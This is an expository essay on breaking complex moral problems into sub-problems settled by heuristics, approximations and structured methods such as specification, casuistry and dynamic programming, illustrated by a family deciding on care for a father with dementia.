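# Breaking complex moral problems into sub-problems solved by heuristics and approximations

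## What moral heuristics, approximations and sub-problems are

A moral heuristic is a simple procedure, such as "keep your promises", for answering a moral question. It ignores some of the relevant information and does not guarantee the best answer in every case. Some moral problems involve too many options, people and consequences for anyone to weigh together. People often divide these problems into smaller ones, settle each with a rule or a rough judgement, and combine the answers. This method is a topic in ethics, but much of its vocabulary comes from psychology, decision theory and computer science, where the same word can have more than one meaning.

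An invented but ordinary case illustrates the terms. An 84-year-old widower has dementia so advanced that he can no longer say where he wants to live. His daughter lives with him and has twice cut her working hours to look after him. His son lives abroad and sends money. Ten years ago the daughter promised her father that he would never go into a care home. He has fallen three times since the spring, and his children have to decide whether he stays at home with paid carers or moves into a care home.

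They are treating several questions as a single decision. What would he have chosen when he still could? What is good for him now, which may be different? How likely is he to have a bad fall in the house, and how likely in a care home? How much of her working life is it fair to ask the daughter to give up? Does the promise still bind her? A doctor could roughly estimate the risk of a fall, but not how much weight the promise deserves.

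Decomposition means dividing a problem into sub-problems like these and then combining the answers. The siblings might rule out every arrangement that leaves him unsafe, rank the rest by how close they come to what he used to want, and check whether the daughter can bear the top one. Each step is far smaller than the whole problem. Decomposition is safest when the parts are separable, meaning that the value of one part does not depend on how the others turn out. That may well not be true here. Staying in the house could be worth a great deal to him with his daughter there and very little without her, in which case the siblings cannot value the house and her job separately and add up the results.

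### Heuristics and bounded rationality

In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) describes a heuristic roughly as a rule of thumb that is fast, easy and reliable enough to be useful. One of his examples is sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat. Food can go bad without smelling bad, but a laboratory test costs more and takes longer. Reliability here is the probability that the procedure gives the correct answer, and the problem statement must specify what counts as correct. Williamson declines to define "heuristic" exactly, and leaves open whether a perfectly reliable procedure can count as one.

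Take-the-best, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied in 1996, is a heuristic for choosing between two options. The chooser ranks cues by how well each one indicates the better option, goes down the list to the first cue on which the options differ, picks the option it favors, and ignores the remaining cues. Siblings comparing two care homes might rank night staffing first, distance second and the garden third. If only one home has a nurse awake at night, they choose that home without considering distance or the garden.

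Williamson doubts that weighing all the pros and cons would do better, even given time. People often have only a faint idea of what weights to use, and his own attempts mostly show him how easily he could tilt the result towards the option he already prefers. He also reports that take-the-best proved surprisingly reliable in experiments comparing it with more elaborate methods. In those experiments, though, the experimenter knew the correct answer, which nobody knows in the widower's case.

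Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. The siblings could decide that a home will do if it lies within half an hour of the daughter's work, has a nurse at night and lets him bring his own bed. They would then visit homes in turn and stop at the first that passes, without finding out whether the next one was better. Satisficing is a way of searching, so people can use it without believing that a good-enough act is as right as the best one. Classic utilitarians held that an act is right only if it maximises the good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains, but they could still satisfice when looking at care homes.

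The term satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, and so does the wider idea behind it. The standard model of a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, write as

a* = arg max ∫ u(o) p(o|a) do, over all actions a in A.

Here A is the set of available actions, u(o) is the value of an outcome o, and p(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a. To apply the formula exactly, the siblings would need to list every possible arrangement and every way each could turn out, then give each outcome a probability and a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's 1955 proposal to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Simon called this bounded rationality,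 a name that Wheeler's *bounded rationality* (2024) traces to a 1957 work. On this view, whether someone reasons well depends partly on how much time, memory and information they have.

Some problems stay difficult even with more information. A problem is intractable when it can be solved in principle, but the time or other resources needed grow too fast as the problem gets larger. Chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, yet players cannot examine every possible sequence of moves. As Agrawal and Danks describe it, players combine a short search with principles such as controlling the centre, and drop a principle when they see a forced checkmate that requires breaking it.

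### Other things called heuristics, and approximation algorithms

A rule of thumb, such as "Don't move him while he is ill", is something a person can state, teach and set aside. Computer scientists also use "heuristic" for a search method that is not guaranteed to find the best answer. The siblings would be running such a search if they started from the present arrangement, changed one thing at a time, kept each change that improved matters, and stopped when no single change helped. They could stop too early, because this search misses pairs of changes that only help together. For example, a flat near the daughter's office might be a clear improvement if she also went back to full-time work, even though either change alone would make things worse.

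Psychologists also use "heuristic" for something people do unknowingly. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. A visitor to a care home who decides beforehand to use the smell of the corridor as a quick check on hygiene is using a rule of thumb. But if the visitor smells baking and leaves convinced that the residents are happy, they have substituted one question for another. Because they didn't choose this procedure, they aren't watching for cases where it goes wrong. Williamson adds that people who rely on a heuristic without recognising it may treat its output as beyond correction, and that philosophers may call that output an intuition.

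An approximation algorithm is stricter than any of these because it comes with a proof that its answer is always within a stated margin of the best. Suppose the siblings have £100 a week for extra services at home and can put a number on the benefit of each, which is a strong assumption. Buying in order of benefit per pound seems sensible but has no such guarantee. If the options are a newspaper that costs £1 and has a benefit of 2, and a day centre that costs £100 and has a benefit of 100, they buy the newspaper first. That leaves £99, which is too little for the day centre. They get a benefit of 2 out of a possible 100, and with other prices and benefits the result could be even worse.

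One more step repairs the method. The siblings draw up their purchases as before, compare the total benefit with that of the single most beneficial service they could afford, and choose whichever is larger. This always secures at least half of the best possible benefit, provided that each service on the list would fit the budget on its own. The purchases made before the money ran short, plus the first service that no longer fitted, would together exceed the budget. They also offer the most benefit for their cost of any services on the list, so their joint benefit is at least as great as that of the best affordable selection. Either those purchases or the extra service must therefore provide at least half of that selection's benefit, and the single most beneficial service is at least as good as the extra one. In the example, the siblings now choose the day centre and get the full benefit of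 100.

More broadly, an approximation is any answer or method that people judge by how close it comes to a stated ideal answer. Regret, in the technical sense, is the value lost by acting on an approximation instead of the ideal answer, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The siblings who bought the newspaper had a regret of 98. The shopping method has a proof that limits this loss, but "Keep your promises" does not, and even the shopping proof covers only the numbers that went in. A moral preference is a person's ranking of the available acts or outcomes on moral grounds. If nobody can measure how strong such preferences are, a limit on the numerical loss doesn't limit the moral loss.

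### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Judging how close a heuristic comes to the right answer requires some account of what would make an answer right. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply it when deciding. A decision procedure is the set of steps an agent follows in deciding what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer a group of objections to act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as any alternative.

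Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, sorts the objections, which all start from the difficulty of applying act utilitarianism, into weaker, stronger and generalised forms. The weaker form is that calculating takes time. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect decided against saving him. The stronger form is a regress. An agent choosing between A and B by calculation has a further option, C, which is to calculate. Since C is also an act, a consistent act utilitarian must consider whether it is worth doing, which is a further act D, and so on without end. For the generalised form, Bales uses Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save gas and electricity by keeping their rooms at 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone will comply and that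 a few warm rooms will not affect the war, so he should heat his own to 70°F. If everyone reasoned this way, the country would lose the war.

Utilitarians usually answered that they could follow rules of thumb instead of calculating. Their critics replied that the agent must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or examine the case, which restarts the regress.

Bales thinks both sides wrongly assume that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of what makes acts right must also decide by estimating and comparing consequences. The account and the decision procedure are logically independent, so an act could be right because it does the most good even if calculation is a hopeless way of finding it. He compares this with physics. A man in a burning building would die in the fire if he stopped to work out his body's mass to learn whether a jump would kill him, but nobody concludes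 that Newton's laws are useless. People with a true criterion would at least know what they were looking for. They could also use it to test their rules of thumb, since on Bales's account a rule is effective if accepting it increases the number of right acts.

Bales seems plainly right about the logic, but his account of the practical side is less satisfying. J. J. C. Smart, one of the act utilitarians he discusses, said explicitly that the criterion was meant to help people choose, and Bales admits that he does not know how an agent could identify the best act in every case. He advises looking at what has worked in similar situations. To follow that advice, someone must be able to tell, at least roughly and afterwards, which acts were right. But the version of the theory that Bales defends makes rightness depend on an act's actual consequences, which can be hard to trace even years later.

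Many consequentialists have nonetheless accepted the gap between criterion and procedure. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that they should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules, and R. M. Hare built a theory of two levels of moral thinking around the gap. Other moral theories can also separate criterion from procedure. Agrawal and Danks use an act-consequentialist criterion as their working example and note that another could replace it. The choice of criterion matters a good deal to the siblings. If the right arrangement is the one their father would have chosen, "do what he said when he was well" is probably a close approximation. But if the right arrangement is the one that does the most good for everyone affected, the same heuristic leaves out the effects on the daughter entirely.

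### Hard choices and strict dilemmas

So far the siblings have been looking for a right answer, assuming there is one. A hard choice has a right answer that is difficult to find, whereas in a strict dilemma every option is wrong.

Everyday and academic usage both blur the difference. Psychologists often call any moral trade-off a dilemma, which Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, find far too broad. Someone who sees a child collapse in the street on the way to meet a friend for coffee has to choose between keeping a promise and saving a life, but the choice is easy. They reserve "genuine" dilemma for situations where every option has a strong moral reason against it and it is fitting to feel torn. Some of these are hard to judge, while others are hard only emotionally. A soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die, because helping them would endanger his comrades and break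 direct orders, may be sure that he is doing the right thing and still find it heart-wrenching. A further possible class is "ultimate" dilemmas, their term for situations in which every option is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are strict dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Ruth Barcan Marcus, Rosalind Hursthouse and Martha Nussbaum think there are, while Earl Conee thinks a permissible option always exists. The usual test case is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must select one of her two children to be murdered or see both killed. On one view, she does something terribly wrong whatever she does, because selecting her own child for death is wrong even when the alternative is worse. On the other, she does nothing wrong because she does the best she can. Much depends on the criterion for right action. If all acts can be ranked on a single scale of goodness and the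 options are finite, some act is at least as good as all the rest, and a theory that calls such an act right rules out strict dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consequentialists who hold that certain values are incomparable can allow for dilemmas with no resolution.

A heuristic can be useful in a hard choice because there is a correct answer, which it can find more or less often. In a strict dilemma every option involves doing wrong, so no procedure can find one that doesn't, however much time and information the agent has. A heuristic can still guide action there. Even those who think Sophie acts wrongly can agree that losing both children is worse, and "save one if you can" helps her avoid that. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane also discuss a hospital director with one liver and two dying boys. Drawing lots would settle who gets the transplant and give each boy an equal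 chance, but if refusing a child a life-saving operation is wrong even in this case, the draw would not make it right.

The daughter could be in either position, depending on her promise. If it lapsed once keeping it became dangerous for her father, she has a hard choice, and "safety first" may well lead her to the right answer. If breaking the promise and leaving him to fall are both wrong, she would choose the same care home by following "safety first", but she would still have wronged him. Her feelings afterwards would not reliably show which case she had faced. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane treat guilt that lasts without any belief that one chose badly as a special marker of an ultimate dilemma, but the philosophers who hold that Sophie does nothing wrong accept that she would feel as if she had.

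## Why exact answers to moral problems are often out of reach

One argument for using heuristics in ethics starts from the limits on what people can work out. In its simplest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Morality requires people to choose the best option open to them.
2. Finding the best option often takes more time, memory or information than anyone has.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
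4. So people may decide moral questions by something less than an exact search.

"Cannot" may mean that people are unable to do the best act or that they are unable to identify it. Suppose the best arrangement for the widower is a night carer, a ground-floor bedroom and two days a week at a day centre. His children can arrange all of that, but they may be unable to work out that this combination is better than the others, just as someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can still turn the dial to the right numbers. If an act that people could find only by luck still counts as one they can do, they may still have a duty to do it. But they can't have a duty to complete a search that is beyond them. The argument is therefore best read as about decision procedures. It leaves open whether the best act is still the right one, as Bales thought it could be.

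Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, draws a stronger conclusion. His "moral tractability thesis" holds, in part, that a theory meant to guide action should give its followers only problems they have the resources to solve. He suggests revising theories that fail this test. A utilitarian who agrees with Bales can refuse to revise the criterion, but would then have to explain how people should decide.

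### Counting the options

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, mainly wants to know what kind of moral machine people could build, but his counts apply equally to people who compare options one by one. He first simplifies the task by giving an imaginary agent an oracle, a device that gives the moral value of any option's outcome in a single step. The agent doesn't have to predict outcomes and only needs to find the option with the highest value.

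An agent choosing among n acts must consult the oracle n times. If the agent also wants separate scores for pleasure, fairness and trust, the work is multiplied by the number of scores, which is still manageable if the agent can add them up.

People often have to choose several acts together. The siblings might hire a night carer, move their father's bedroom downstairs, book the day centre and cut the daughter's working hours, in any combination. The night carer and the shorter hours might each help a lot alone but add little to each other. Stenseke compares this to a salad bar, where someone who likes both sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may find the mixture disgusting. When acts interact in this way, the agent has to evaluate whole combinations. There are 2^n combinations of n acts, or 2^n − 1 without the empty one. The siblings' four acts give 15 combinations: four single acts, six pairs,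 four sets of three and the full set.

The order may matter too. Moving the father's bedroom before a stranger starts sitting with him at night might upset him less than doing it afterwards. The four acts then make 64 plans, because each pair can come in two orders, each set of three in six, and the full set in 24. The table shows how the number of plans to compare grows with the number of acts.

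| Acts available | Choose one | Choose one or two | Choose any number | Choose any number, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10^32 |

Checking every unordered combination of thirty acts would take about 34 years at one per second. Speed helps less than one might expect because each extra act doubles the number of combinations. At a billion per second, fifty acts take 13 days and sixty take about 37 years. (Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years for sixty acts is an error.) The number grows this quickly because any number of acts can interact. If a plan can include at most two acts, the thirty-act problem shrinks to 465 comparisons, which take less than eight minutes at one per second.

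If the values followed no pattern, even a cleverer method could not avoid the full search, because any combination the agent skipped might be the best one and the values of the others would not reveal it. A pattern may let the agent search less. For example, if the acts don't interact, the agent can take every act that has a positive value by itself, which needs only n consultations.

Between these extremes are many NP-hard problems. A quick method for solving every case of one NP-hard problem would yield a quick method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, including many puzzles in scheduling, packing and logic. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists believe that none does, and Stenseke assumes they are right.

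He also assumes that a moral problem comes with a complete list of acts and a number for the value of each outcome. He argues that real problems contain at least as much information as these simplified ones, which therefore set a reasonable lower limit on the difficulty. This is doubtful, because extra information can make a problem easier. If the siblings learn that the daughter's employer won't let her cut her hours, they can rule out about half of their combinations. We can't tell from the counts how large most moral problems are, only how large one can become.

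### Uncertainty, other people and duties

Without an oracle, people have to estimate what their acts will lead to. Stenseke discusses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows linking each uncertain fact to the facts it depends on. In his example, a public holiday affects how many operators are on duty at a railway station, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley. The probability of the last fact is quick to calculate when the facts form a simple chain, but exact calculation is NP-hard in general when many facts depend on many others. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard. Restricting the network can make the calculation manageable, but it may leave out causes that matter.

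Other people make moral problems harder to solve exactly because the best action may depend on what they will do, which may depend on what they expect. The daughter might go part-time only if she expects her brother to keep sending money, while he might keep sending it only if he expects her to go part-time. An agent who considers four models of other people at each of four levels of such reasoning has about 256 hard planning problems to solve.

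Limited reasoning can occasionally be an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Perfectly rational players who know how many rounds they will play betray each other in every one. Stenseke cites a 1985 proof by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable among players whose memories are too small to count the rounds.

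Duty-based ethics may seem easier to apply, since someone who follows rules doesn't have to compare all the consequences. Checking a single plan against a set of duties can be quick. Stenseke reports a 2020 finding by Felix Lindner and colleagues that the time needed to judge a plan by duty-based principles grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian test was far harder.

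Finding a plan that breaks no duty can be harder than checking one. Suppose that if the father stays at home, someone must be awake at night. If that person is the daughter, she must not work the next day, and if she gives up work, her brother must pay more. With enough duties that link several choices at once, working out whether any plan satisfies them all becomes the Boolean satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check. Logicians who build formal systems for reasoning about obligations face similar difficulties. Stenseke describes one such system that is tractable but can express only a narrow range of statements.

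Kantians face a further difficulty before they calculate anything. Kant's categorical imperative allows people to act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will to become a universal law. The philosopher Dennett (1986) points out in *The Moral First Aid Manual* that it is far from clear how broadly or narrowly to word the maxim, and that the possible wordings seem endless. The daughter could describe the same act as "moving a parent to where he will be safe" or "breaking a promise to someone who can no longer object", and the two descriptions may well lead to different verdicts.

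### Mill's almanac and Dennett's objections

John Stuart Mill thought that lack of time before acting was no objection to utilitarianism, because people could do the calculations in advance. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), in a passage Dennett quotes, he compared morality with navigation. Navigation rests on astronomy, but sailors "go to sea with it ready calculated" in the Nautical Almanac, whose tables give the positions of the sun, moon, planets and major stars throughout the coming year. Mill held that people likewise go through life with their minds already made up on the common questions of right and wrong. If he is right, "keep your promises" is the stored result of an earlier calculation, and the shortage of time at the moment of choice matters much less.

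Storing moral answers in advance doesn't avoid the work of finding them. Stenseke notes that an agent with the right act stored for every situation could respond at once, but would need room for all the entries. If thirty yes-or-no facts could each make a difference, there would be more than a billion entries, and somebody would have to work out each one. The Nautical Almanac, by contrast, stays short because the planets move in a regular way that doesn't depend on what sailors do.

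Dennett has three objections to Mill's comparison of ethics with navigation. No ethical theory is as widely accepted as astronomy. Ethics has no workable method of calculation like the one navigators use. And nobody has ever derived the everyday rules from a theory, so people are only guessing that the theory would support them. Dennett imagines a weather bureau with a reliable forecasting method that needs a month on a bank of supercomputers to predict tomorrow's weather. The staff show the machines to visitors, but they make the daily forecast by looking at the maps, consulting their favourite sayings or their aching joints, and taking a vote.

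The lack of agreement seems the least damaging of these points, because convinced utilitarians could still calculate an almanac for one another. The missing derivation is more serious, because a moral rule would need one to resemble an entry in the almanac. Mill could argue from experience that the rules have survived many generations of use, but he would then be relying on a track record instead of a calculation. Stenseke calls this kind of trust "optimistic conservatism". A rule can last because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, even if a different rule would have served them better, and its survival doesn't show how well untried rules would work.

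A track record also requires some way of scoring the results. Dennett illustrates the difficulty with chess programs, which cannot search to the end of the game, so they estimate how good a position is after a few moves. A position that looks good five half-moves ahead can look disastrous at seven, so programmers make the program continue through any series of captures until the position is stable. Programmers can also check the estimates, because checkmate shows who won and they can work backwards from it to find the value of earlier moves.

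Dennett argues that life, unlike chess, has no checkmate and no rule for recognising when events have settled enough to judge. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. Seven years later, he thought it was still impossible to say whether it was good or bad that the accident had happened. It might have frightened the industry into preventing something worse, or pushed electricity companies towards coal, which also kills people.

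Three Mile Island is an extreme case, however, because it affected a whole country's energy policy. If residents of one care home break fewer hips than residents of another and are just as content, the siblings can count that in the first home's favour without waiting to learn the long-term consequences. Dennett's point is strongest against rules for policies and institutions, and weaker against rules for acts whose main effects are local and short-lived. But even a reliable count of broken hips would not help the siblings decide how much the promise matters.

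### Small problems and permissible acts

Many moral problems are small enough to solve exactly. The siblings could talk through all 15 combinations of their four acts in an evening, and Stenseke accepts that intractability matters little when a problem is sure to stay that size. Some large cases of an NP-hard problem may also be easy, because NP-hardness only rules out a quick method that works for all cases, assuming the usual belief about NP-hard problems is correct. Sometimes all the difficulty comes from one feature of the problem, and people can solve large cases quickly as long as that feature stays small.

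But some problems are small only because someone has already shortened the list of options. Dennett complains that ethical discussions often give the agent a ready-made choice, such as stuffing envelopes for Oxfam or going to a film. The agent could also spend the hour watching the news, answering letters or talking to his daughter. Comparing only two options, however exactly, doesn't give an exact answer to how he should spend the hour. The siblings also arrived at their four acts without surveying everything a family could do.

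A problem can also be too big to solve exactly without being intractable in the technical sense. The time it takes to read applications grows only in proportion to their number, but a philosophy department that received 250,000 applications for one fellowship, as in Dennett's example, still couldn't read them all. The premise that people often lack the resources to find the best option therefore doesn't depend entirely on NP-hardness or exponential growth.

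Another objection is that morality doesn't require the best option. On many views the siblings can do enough for their father without doing the most they could, so they only need to find a permissible act. How much this shortens the search depends on what makes an act permissible. If most of the 15 combinations are permissible, the siblings will soon find one. If an act has to be at least nine-tenths as good as the best, they need some idea of how good the best is. If it has to satisfy every duty, they may face the satisfiability problem again.

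Stenseke replies that an agent aiming at permissibility still has to meet a standard, and that someone has to justify where that standard is set, though he allows that this may be possible in particular contexts. His reply is reasonable, but meeting a fixed standard can be much easier than finding the best act. In any case, the objection does not undermine the argument's conclusion, because if morality requires only a permissible act, people never had a duty to search for the best one, whether or not the search was feasible.

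### Why hardness does not show that heuristics work

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people may use something less than an exact search, not that any particular shortcut will do well. For the agent with thirty acts, the values of the combinations might follow no pattern. If the agent then asks the oracle about a thousand combinations and takes the best of them, the chance that it is the best overall is about one in a million, and the best overall could be better by any amount. No other shortcut would improve on this, because the irregularity that makes exact search so long also leaves a heuristic no pattern to exploit.

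Problems with a clear structure can also be hard to approximate. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, whose manager wants to minimize mischief. The babysitters know what a child is doing only while they are watching that child, and the other children keep acting in the meantime. This is a version of the restless bandit problem. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that even deciding whether the best schedule would earn a reward above zero is at least as hard as the usual NP-hard problems.

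So no quick method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best result, unless the usual belief about hard problems is wrong. Suppose a quick method always earned at least a tenth of the best possible reward. It would earn something exactly when the best schedule did, so the manager could use it to answer the question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved to be hard.

A heuristic might still find the exact answer most of the time without guaranteeing anything about the rest. In *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) review what computer scientists have proved about how often this can happen. For NP-hard problems, many of the success rates people would like are unattainable unless classes of problem that experts believe to be different turn out to be the same. Yet they also note that heuristics often do so well in practice that they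 seem almost always right, and discuss how theory might explain this. These findings are compatible because a limit on how a method performs across all possible cases doesn't determine how it performs on the ones people actually meet.

The siblings' shopping problem is more encouraging. Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general, but the repaired method can still guarantee at least half the best possible benefit, because the costs and benefits of the services simply add together. The guarantee would fail if the services interacted like the tomatoes and the pineapple.

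Defending "keep your promises" as a heuristic requires similar facts about the situations in which people make promises. For example, people who receive promises may usually know what is good for them, and they may make plans based on what they were told. Both could be true of most promises but false of the daughter's promise to her father, now that he has forgotten it and can no longer judge where he would be safe.

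## Ways to divide a moral problem

So far the widower's children have taken their questions in whatever order they came up. They could be more systematic in at least four ways: sort the questions by the kind of answer each needs, consider one duty at a time, compare the case with others that people have already settled, or start from the final decision and work back to the present one. These methods divide the problem differently and don't always lead to the same answer.

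### Facts, concepts and values

Suppose the daughter says her father isn't safe at home and the son says he is. They could be disagreeing about how often he will fall, about what "safe" means, or about how much danger is worth accepting so that he can stay in his own house. To divide the problem by kind of question, they would take five steps:

1. Write down each disputed claim.
2. Decide whether evidence, a definition or a moral judgement would settle it, and split any claim that needs more than one of these.
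3. Answer the factual questions, with help from people who know the subject.
4. Agree on what the disputed words mean.
5. Answer the remaining moral questions, taking the earlier answers as given.

Sometimes the earlier steps leave little to decide in the last one. Whether the daughter's promise rules out a rented flat with a nurse on call depends on whether the flat counts as a care home. If neither she nor her father would have called it that, moving him there may not break the promise. But a definition can settle a moral question without anyone noticing. If the siblings call a home "unsafe" whenever he is likely to fall there more than once a year, they have already decided how much risk is acceptable.

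Hospital staff use a looser division. Albert Jonsen, Mark Siegler and William Winslade (a philosopher, a physician and a lawyer) sort the details of a difficult case into four boxes: medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and contextual features such as family, money and law. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* likens this to the history-taking and physical examination that medical students learn. The boxes make it harder to forget a topic, but they don't separate facts from values, since a judgement about quality of life involves both.

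*A five-step model for ethically informed decision-making* (Arler, 2013) divides a decision into five steps in a fixed order. Planners deciding whether to build a road would first weigh its good and bad consequences without considering who bears them. They would then ask whether it treats anyone unfairly or places an exceptional burden on anyone, and what a person of good judgement would decide. The last two steps are a fair dialogue among everyone with a stake and a fair procedure, such as a vote, a trial or drawing lots. Arler developed the model for teaching and doesn't claim that officials decide this way. The last step differs in kind from the others because a vote can settle what people will do without settling which values matter most.

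### One duty at a time

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), divided moral problems by duty. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it. Someone using the list would find the duties that apply, work out which act each one supports, and then judge which act is right considering them all. The daughter's promise supports keeping her father at home, the duty to help him may support moving him, and gratitude could support either. Ross gave no formula for the final judgement, but he held that an overridden duty still leaves an obligation, so if she moves her father she should try to make up for the broken promise.

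Medical ethicists often use a shorter list from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, doing good, not doing harm, and justice. The ethical matrix, a method for judging new biotechnologies, divides the problem by affected party as well as by principle. Mihailov (2017), in *Complexitatea judecării morale*, illustrates it with milk production. Participants list the parties and state what each principle requires for each of them. Respect for autonomy requires that farmers be free to manage their farms, that consumers have a choice, and that cows be free to move. The participants then give each principle a numerical weight and compare using the technology with not using it.

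Mihailov objects that such procedures include a weighing step without fully explaining how to do it. He thinks the result is closer to an opinion poll than to a weighing of reasons, because participants choose the weights from their own points of view. He also cites evidence that assigning these numerical weights is the least reliable stage of the process.

In 1990 Henry Richardson proposed specification, a method that avoids much of this weighing by making a general norm more precise until the conflict disappears. The agent states the two norms, finds the circumstances in which they clash, and adds a clause to one of them about when, how or towards whom it applies. The clause must be relevant to the original norm, and anyone who satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original. The agent then checks how well the new norm fits with their other moral beliefs. The daughter might narrow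 "keep your promises" to "keep your promises about where someone will live, as long as this doesn't put them in serious danger". If her father is in serious danger at home, the promise no longer counts against moving him.

She could just as easily narrow the other norm to "protect people from danger, unless they accepted the risk while they could still judge it". That would also remove the conflict, but her father might then stay at home. To choose between the two versions, she has to decide which fits better with her other moral beliefs, and this may well involve the weighing she hoped to avoid. Norbert Paulo's *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics* separates developing a norm from applying it, according to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Once the daughter has her exception, applying it is simple deduction, but the exception still needs a justification.

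Specification may also never be complete. According to the uncodifiability thesis, which *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends, nobody can fully state how the moral features of a situation depend on its other features. If so, some further fact, such as the daughter hurting her back each time she lifts her father, could always call for another clause. Beauchamp and Childress themselves accept that some conflicts remain even after very detailed specification. Mihailov's example is a Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion.

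### Settled cases

Casuistry starts from cases instead of general norms. Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). On their account, moral arguments rest on paradigm cases, in which the right verdict is clear. The agent finds the paradigm that best fits the new case, lists the similarities and differences, and adopts the same verdict unless a difference matters enough to prevent it. This replaces the question "What should we do?" with smaller questions about whether each difference matters.

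An example from Plato is a possible paradigm for the daughter's case. A man borrows a weapon from a friend, who later goes mad and asks for it back, and most people agree that the man shouldn't return it. The daughter's father also can't judge what is good for him any more, and keeping her promise would be dangerous too. But Plato's friend didn't lend the weapon with his madness in mind, whereas her father may have asked for the promise because he feared becoming helpless. In that respect he is more like a dying woman whose son promises to look after her dog. She will never be able to object if her son gives the dog away, but most people would say that he should keep his word.

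Jonsen and Toulmin recognise that a paradigm may fit only ambiguously, or that two may conflict, as these do. They expect a community's moral practice to clarify gradually which exceptions are justified and which paradigm a case belongs under. If the facts behind a paradigm change radically, people may need a new rule. Neither process is much help to a family that has to decide this month. Casuistry also depends on the settled verdicts being right, and comparing new cases with them is a poor way to find out if they are wrong.

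### Later choices first

The siblings' decision is really a series of decisions. Each month they could leave things as they are, arrange more help or move their father, depending on his condition. If he could be in any of ten conditions in each of twelve months, they have 120 situations to plan for. With three options in each, there are about 2 × 10^57 complete plans. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, avoids comparing them all:

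1. Start with the final month and find the best option for each condition he could be in.
2. Record the expected value of that option.
3. Go back one month and add each option's immediate value to the recorded values of the conditions it could lead to, weighting everything by its probability.
4. Record the best option and its value for each condition, and repeat until the present.

The siblings would then have to evaluate only 360 combinations of month, condition and option. In symbols, they calculate

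V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)].

Here V(s, t) is the best expected value available from condition s at time t, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that option a leads from condition s to condition s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the value gained or lost in that transition. The siblings can reuse the later answers only if the best way to continue from a condition doesn't depend on how their father got there. If a promise made in March changes what they owe him in June, their description of his situation in June has to include the promise.

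### Whether to steal insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same backward reasoning with more than one moral theory. The researchers want to help machines make ethical decisions, but their test case is about people, and they trace it to the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

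In the small version of their model, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. He starts alive but without insulin, and he has a 60% chance of dying each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. The model's six states are the starting position, Hal's death while waiting and these four outcomes.

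An act utilitarian who scores each death as −10 can start with the second hour. Waiting then has an expected value of −6 and stealing −5, so Hal should steal if he is still alive without insulin. In the first hour, stealing again has a value of −5. Waiting has a value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, where the −5 from the second hour stands for everything that could happen if he survives the first. He should therefore steal at once.

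Utilitarianism implies that Hal should steal, but a second theory forbids any chance of breaking the law, so under it he should wait. Kolker and colleagues let the people responsible for a decision rank the theories by number, with lower numbers taking priority and ties allowed. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks first and waits if the second theory does.

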